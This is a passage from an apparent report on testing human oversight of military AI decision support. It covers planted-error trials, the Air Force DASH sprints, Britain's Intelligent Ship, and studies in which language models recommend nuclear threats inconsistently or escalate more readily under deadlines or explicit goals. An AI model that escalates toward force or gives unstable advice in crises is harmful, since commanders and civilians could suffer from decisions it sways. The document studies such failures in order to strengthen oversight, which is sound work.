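A high rejection rate can also mislead. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when an attack threatened high collateral damage. Some of that aversion may have been sound caution. Testers can distinguish an officer who wrongly dismisses good advice from one who declines a strike for good reason only with an answer key.

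All five measures miss options that never reach the screen, a danger that War on the Rocks (2026) also raises. An evaluator can test for this by removing the best option, such as hailing the boat, from the list in a few cases and counting how often the officer thinks of it anyway.

### A planted-error trial

Good software makes few mistakes, so an evaluator who waits for them may wait for weeks. Planting mistakes is quicker. Suppose a frigate's crew receives 400 recommendations during an exercise, and the control team has replaced 40 correct ones with wrong ones. The crew rejects 34 of the 40 wrong recommendations (85%) and 18 of the 360 correct ones (5%).

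With only 40 errors, the result depends partly on luck, and the same crew might have caught 31 or 37 on another day. For 34 out of 40, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 71% to 93%. The method used to calculate this interval would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such trials.

This result shows that the crew is not approving everything, since it would then have caught none of the planted errors. The crew isn't rejecting advice at random either. It rejected 52 of the 400 recommendations, or 13%, and a random 13% would have included only about five of the planted errors. But the trial doesn't show whether the crew meets an 80% or a 90% standard, because both figures lie inside the interval.

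A firmer answer takes many more errors. The approximate number needed is:

planted errors = 3.84 × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin²

A margin of 5 percentage points either way requires about 196 errors (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05²), and a margin of 3 points requires about 544. With one error in ten recommendations and 30 recommendations an hour, 200 errors would take about 67 hours of watchkeeping, which a navy could spread over several crews.

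For the worst mistakes, such as firing at a fishing boat, 85% is far too low. To show that crews miss fewer than 1% of these errors, the navy needs them to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. A crew that really missed 1% would catch all 300 only about one time in twenty.

These calculations assume that each error is an independent test, but a tired officer may miss several in one watch. Suppose the 40 errors came in eight watches of five, and results within a watch had a correlation of 0.25. The 40 errors would carry as much information as 40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 64% to 95%. Adding watches and crews therefore narrows the interval more than adding errors to the same watch.

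An average can also hide a weakness. If the crew caught only four of the eight errors that involved identifying boats at night, but 30 of the other 32, it still caught 85% overall, but it should not approve shots at night.

The errors have to be realistic too. A crew that meets one wrong recommendation in ten will be more alert than one that meets one in a hundred, so the trial probably overstates how well the crew would do at sea. Before the trial, a second team with unlimited time should confirm that each error is detectable, because missing an undetectable error reflects the information on the screen rather than the officer's performance.

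### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published the best-known figures on planning with AI, from a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military coding team build tools for one step of battle management, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of its own staff.

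In the Air Force's first DASH sprint, American and Canadian battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight, worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* covers the second sprint. Seven teams supplied software for the third, which the 505th Command and Control Wing's training squadron hosted for American, Canadian and British operators (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

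| Sprint | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Decide which actions against a contact are possible, permitted and desirable | Teams with AI decided seven times faster and software produced three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose the best weapon system for a target | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. Software: 10 in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people, but some machine plans would not have worked |
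| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build whole courses of action, including support such as refuelling | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | People: 48% of plans workable. Best software: 97% |

The gain in speed is too large to dismiss, but the quality figures need more care. Only the best tool reached 97%, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the tool's makers had reformatted all the briefing data so that the software could use it. The human planners had about 20 pages to absorb, some of it on subjects outside their training. The Air Force had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting, and gave people an hour to solve them. The 48% therefore measures how staff handle unfamiliar problems under pressure, and would probably be higher for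 their normal work.

The Air Force also judged the plans itself. Neither Henley, who works in the wing's public affairs office, nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written. A navy repeating the experiment should hide each plan's origin from the judges and have two of them mark each plan independently.

The tasks left out much of what a staff does, since writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. The experiment used unclassified approximations of real performance data, and people added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. Earlier, in the second sprint, some plans had called for infrared-guided weapons under cloud, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This kind of error is worth planting in a test because the plan looks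 sensible to anyone who hasn't checked the forecast.

The larger gap, for the question of command, is that the third sprint's figures compare software with people working alone. They can't show whether an officer choosing among the machine's plans would have noticed the bad ones. If 3% of plans are unworkable and the faults are independent, about a quarter of lists of ten plans contain at least one unworkable plan (1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%). In the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need 50 minutes to read one company's solutions to a single problem. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the programme, as saying that a human would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable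 future".

In their call for proposals, reposted by BidNet Direct, the organisers also asked how many decisions the human-machine team missed and how confident operators were in its solutions. The published accounts of the third sprint give no figures for either. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint in which the rules of engagement changed during a run, but gives no performance figures. Navies should also change the rules mid-run, because an officer who keeps approving plans that the new rules forbid has stopped reading the plans.

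### Britain's Intelligent Ship

Intelligent Ship, a British project, came closer to the situation aboard a frigate, where several programs advise several officers at once. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, ran it in three phases. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) reports on trials in a simulated operations room near Portsmouth. In the scenario, the ship was gathering information in a blockaded strait ahead of a carrier group. Military advisers played the captain, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the marine engineer. AI agents interpreted naval orders, planned routes, managed engines, predicted enemy moves, recommended weapons and ranked repairs.

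The researchers compared two arrangements. In one, each agent advised its own officer, and the officers passed information between the agents. In the other, the agents exchanged information directly. Over five runs, officers felt less hurried when the agents were connected, particularly in air defence and damage control. But they spoke to each other less, trusted the system less, and reported knowing less about the situation during planning and transit.

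This pattern should worry a navy that wants its commanders to decide. Officers learn information as they carry it between programs, so connecting the programs saves them work but also removes that chance to learn. The evidence is thin, though. Cooke and Tate call it only indicative, because there were few operators, they had little training on the agents and they never swapped roles. The team also ran the connected version first, so officers may have understood more in the second version because they had already seen the scenario. It measured awareness with a questionnaire, which records how much officers thought they knew. An evaluator could instead freeze the displays and ask each officer to mark the boats on a blank chart.

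The project did not compare its system with a present-day operations room. Tate, Purvis and colleagues explain in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that crews were much more familiar with current equipment than with the new agents, so the comparison might have measured their inexperience. Omitting it was reasonable for an early prototype, but a navy about to buy such a system needs to make that comparison.

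A smaller finding, from Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, would be easy to act on. When an agent offered no plan, officers could not tell whether it had failed or was still calculating, which affected their trust and their grasp of the situation. Tate and Cooke add that by the project's end nobody had tested the system with realistic data, which is noisier than a simulator's.

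### Language models in simulated crises

Staffs may also ask a language model whether to escalate, and its answers can be inconsistent. The strongest recent study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

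The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Almost all of these choices were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

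Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The models chose from a fixed list and could not ask for more information. The questions had no correct answers to mark against, and no human experts answered them, so people might have disagreed just as much. The researchers also used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. No commander took part, and the findings hold only for the model versions tested.

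Other work suggests that a game's set-up strongly affects how readily models escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75% of those with one, as it became far more willing to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that models avoided war until one side received an explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. They studied only three cases with a few runs each, and don't claim to know the cause.

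None of these studies shows what an officer does with such advice. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has used language models in planning and command exercises, but that their effect on human decisions is unexplored. To find out, a navy could ask a model the same question repeatedly until it had one answer recommending a warning shot and another recommending patience. It could then show each answer to half of a group of officers, giving them all the same evidence. If most officers follow whichever answer they receive, their decisions depend on which answer the model happened to produce.

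### An exercise in five stages

Most of these tests fit into one exercise in which conditions worsen in stages. Suppose the frigate is again escorting a tanker, with its weapons disabled. The evaluators set the pass marks in advance, and the ones below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the evaluators do | Result that sends the design back |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Plant 40 errors among 400 recommendations, and repeat some cases with one fact changed | The lower end of the interval for errors caught is below 70%, the crew rejects over 10% of correct advice, or it approves any shot at a civilian boat |
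| Overload | Double the recommendations from 19 an hour to 38, then send ten boats at once | The share of errors caught falls by 15 points or more, or a warning about a real attacker expires unread |
| False data | Swap two track numbers, feed in a false position and supply an outdated list of protected sites | The crew does something irreversible because no screen showed the data's age or source, or a conflict with another sensor |
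| Lost link | Cut the picket's link without warning while it is blocking a boat | The picket departs from its lost-link setting, leaves its missiles unlocked or obeys two controllers, or the watch can't say what it will do next |
| AI withdrawn | Switch off the decision-support software in the middle of a watch | Within six minutes, the crew has neither rebuilt an accurate picture nor begun a planned withdrawal |

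In normal operation, the lowest passing score would be 34 of 40 planted errors caught. A single catch could therefore decide the result, which is a good reason to plant more errors if the navy has time.

Evaluators can overload officers with requests to test whether approval becomes a formality when they hurry to keep up, as the queue model predicts. Comparing the share of planted errors that officers catch at two paces takes a larger sample than measuring it at one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 70%, the evaluators need about 120 planted errors at each pace. They should also watch whether the captain uses the remedies agreed before sailing, such as calling a second reviewer.

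False data differs from a planted error because the software may process a bad input correctly. Checking the software's logic then won't help the crew, but comparing the data with what they can see outside might. The lost-link stage needs real vessels because simulated radios fail in simpler ways than real ones, and NATO's sea trials already bring suitable vessels together.

The stage in which the AI is withdrawn is the hardest to mark. Tate and Cooke expect that future ships may not be able to return to manual operation, because the systems will be too complex or the crews too small. A crew that can't do the software's job by hand therefore fails only if it also has no safe alternative, such as turning the tanker back to open water and ordering the picket to hold its fire. The evaluators should compare the crew with one that has trained without the software, because otherwise they can't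 tell whether the crew has lost skill or the task is difficult.

Crews should go through the three middle stages in different orders, so that the effect of practice isn't mistaken for improvement. A crew that fails a stage may need more training, but if three trained crews fail in the same way, the navy should change the design. It then has to repeat the whole exercise with new errors, because fixing one stage can cause a failure in another. For instance, requiring a second source before every approval might raise the catch rate in normal running but leave the officer unable to keep up when ten boats arrive.
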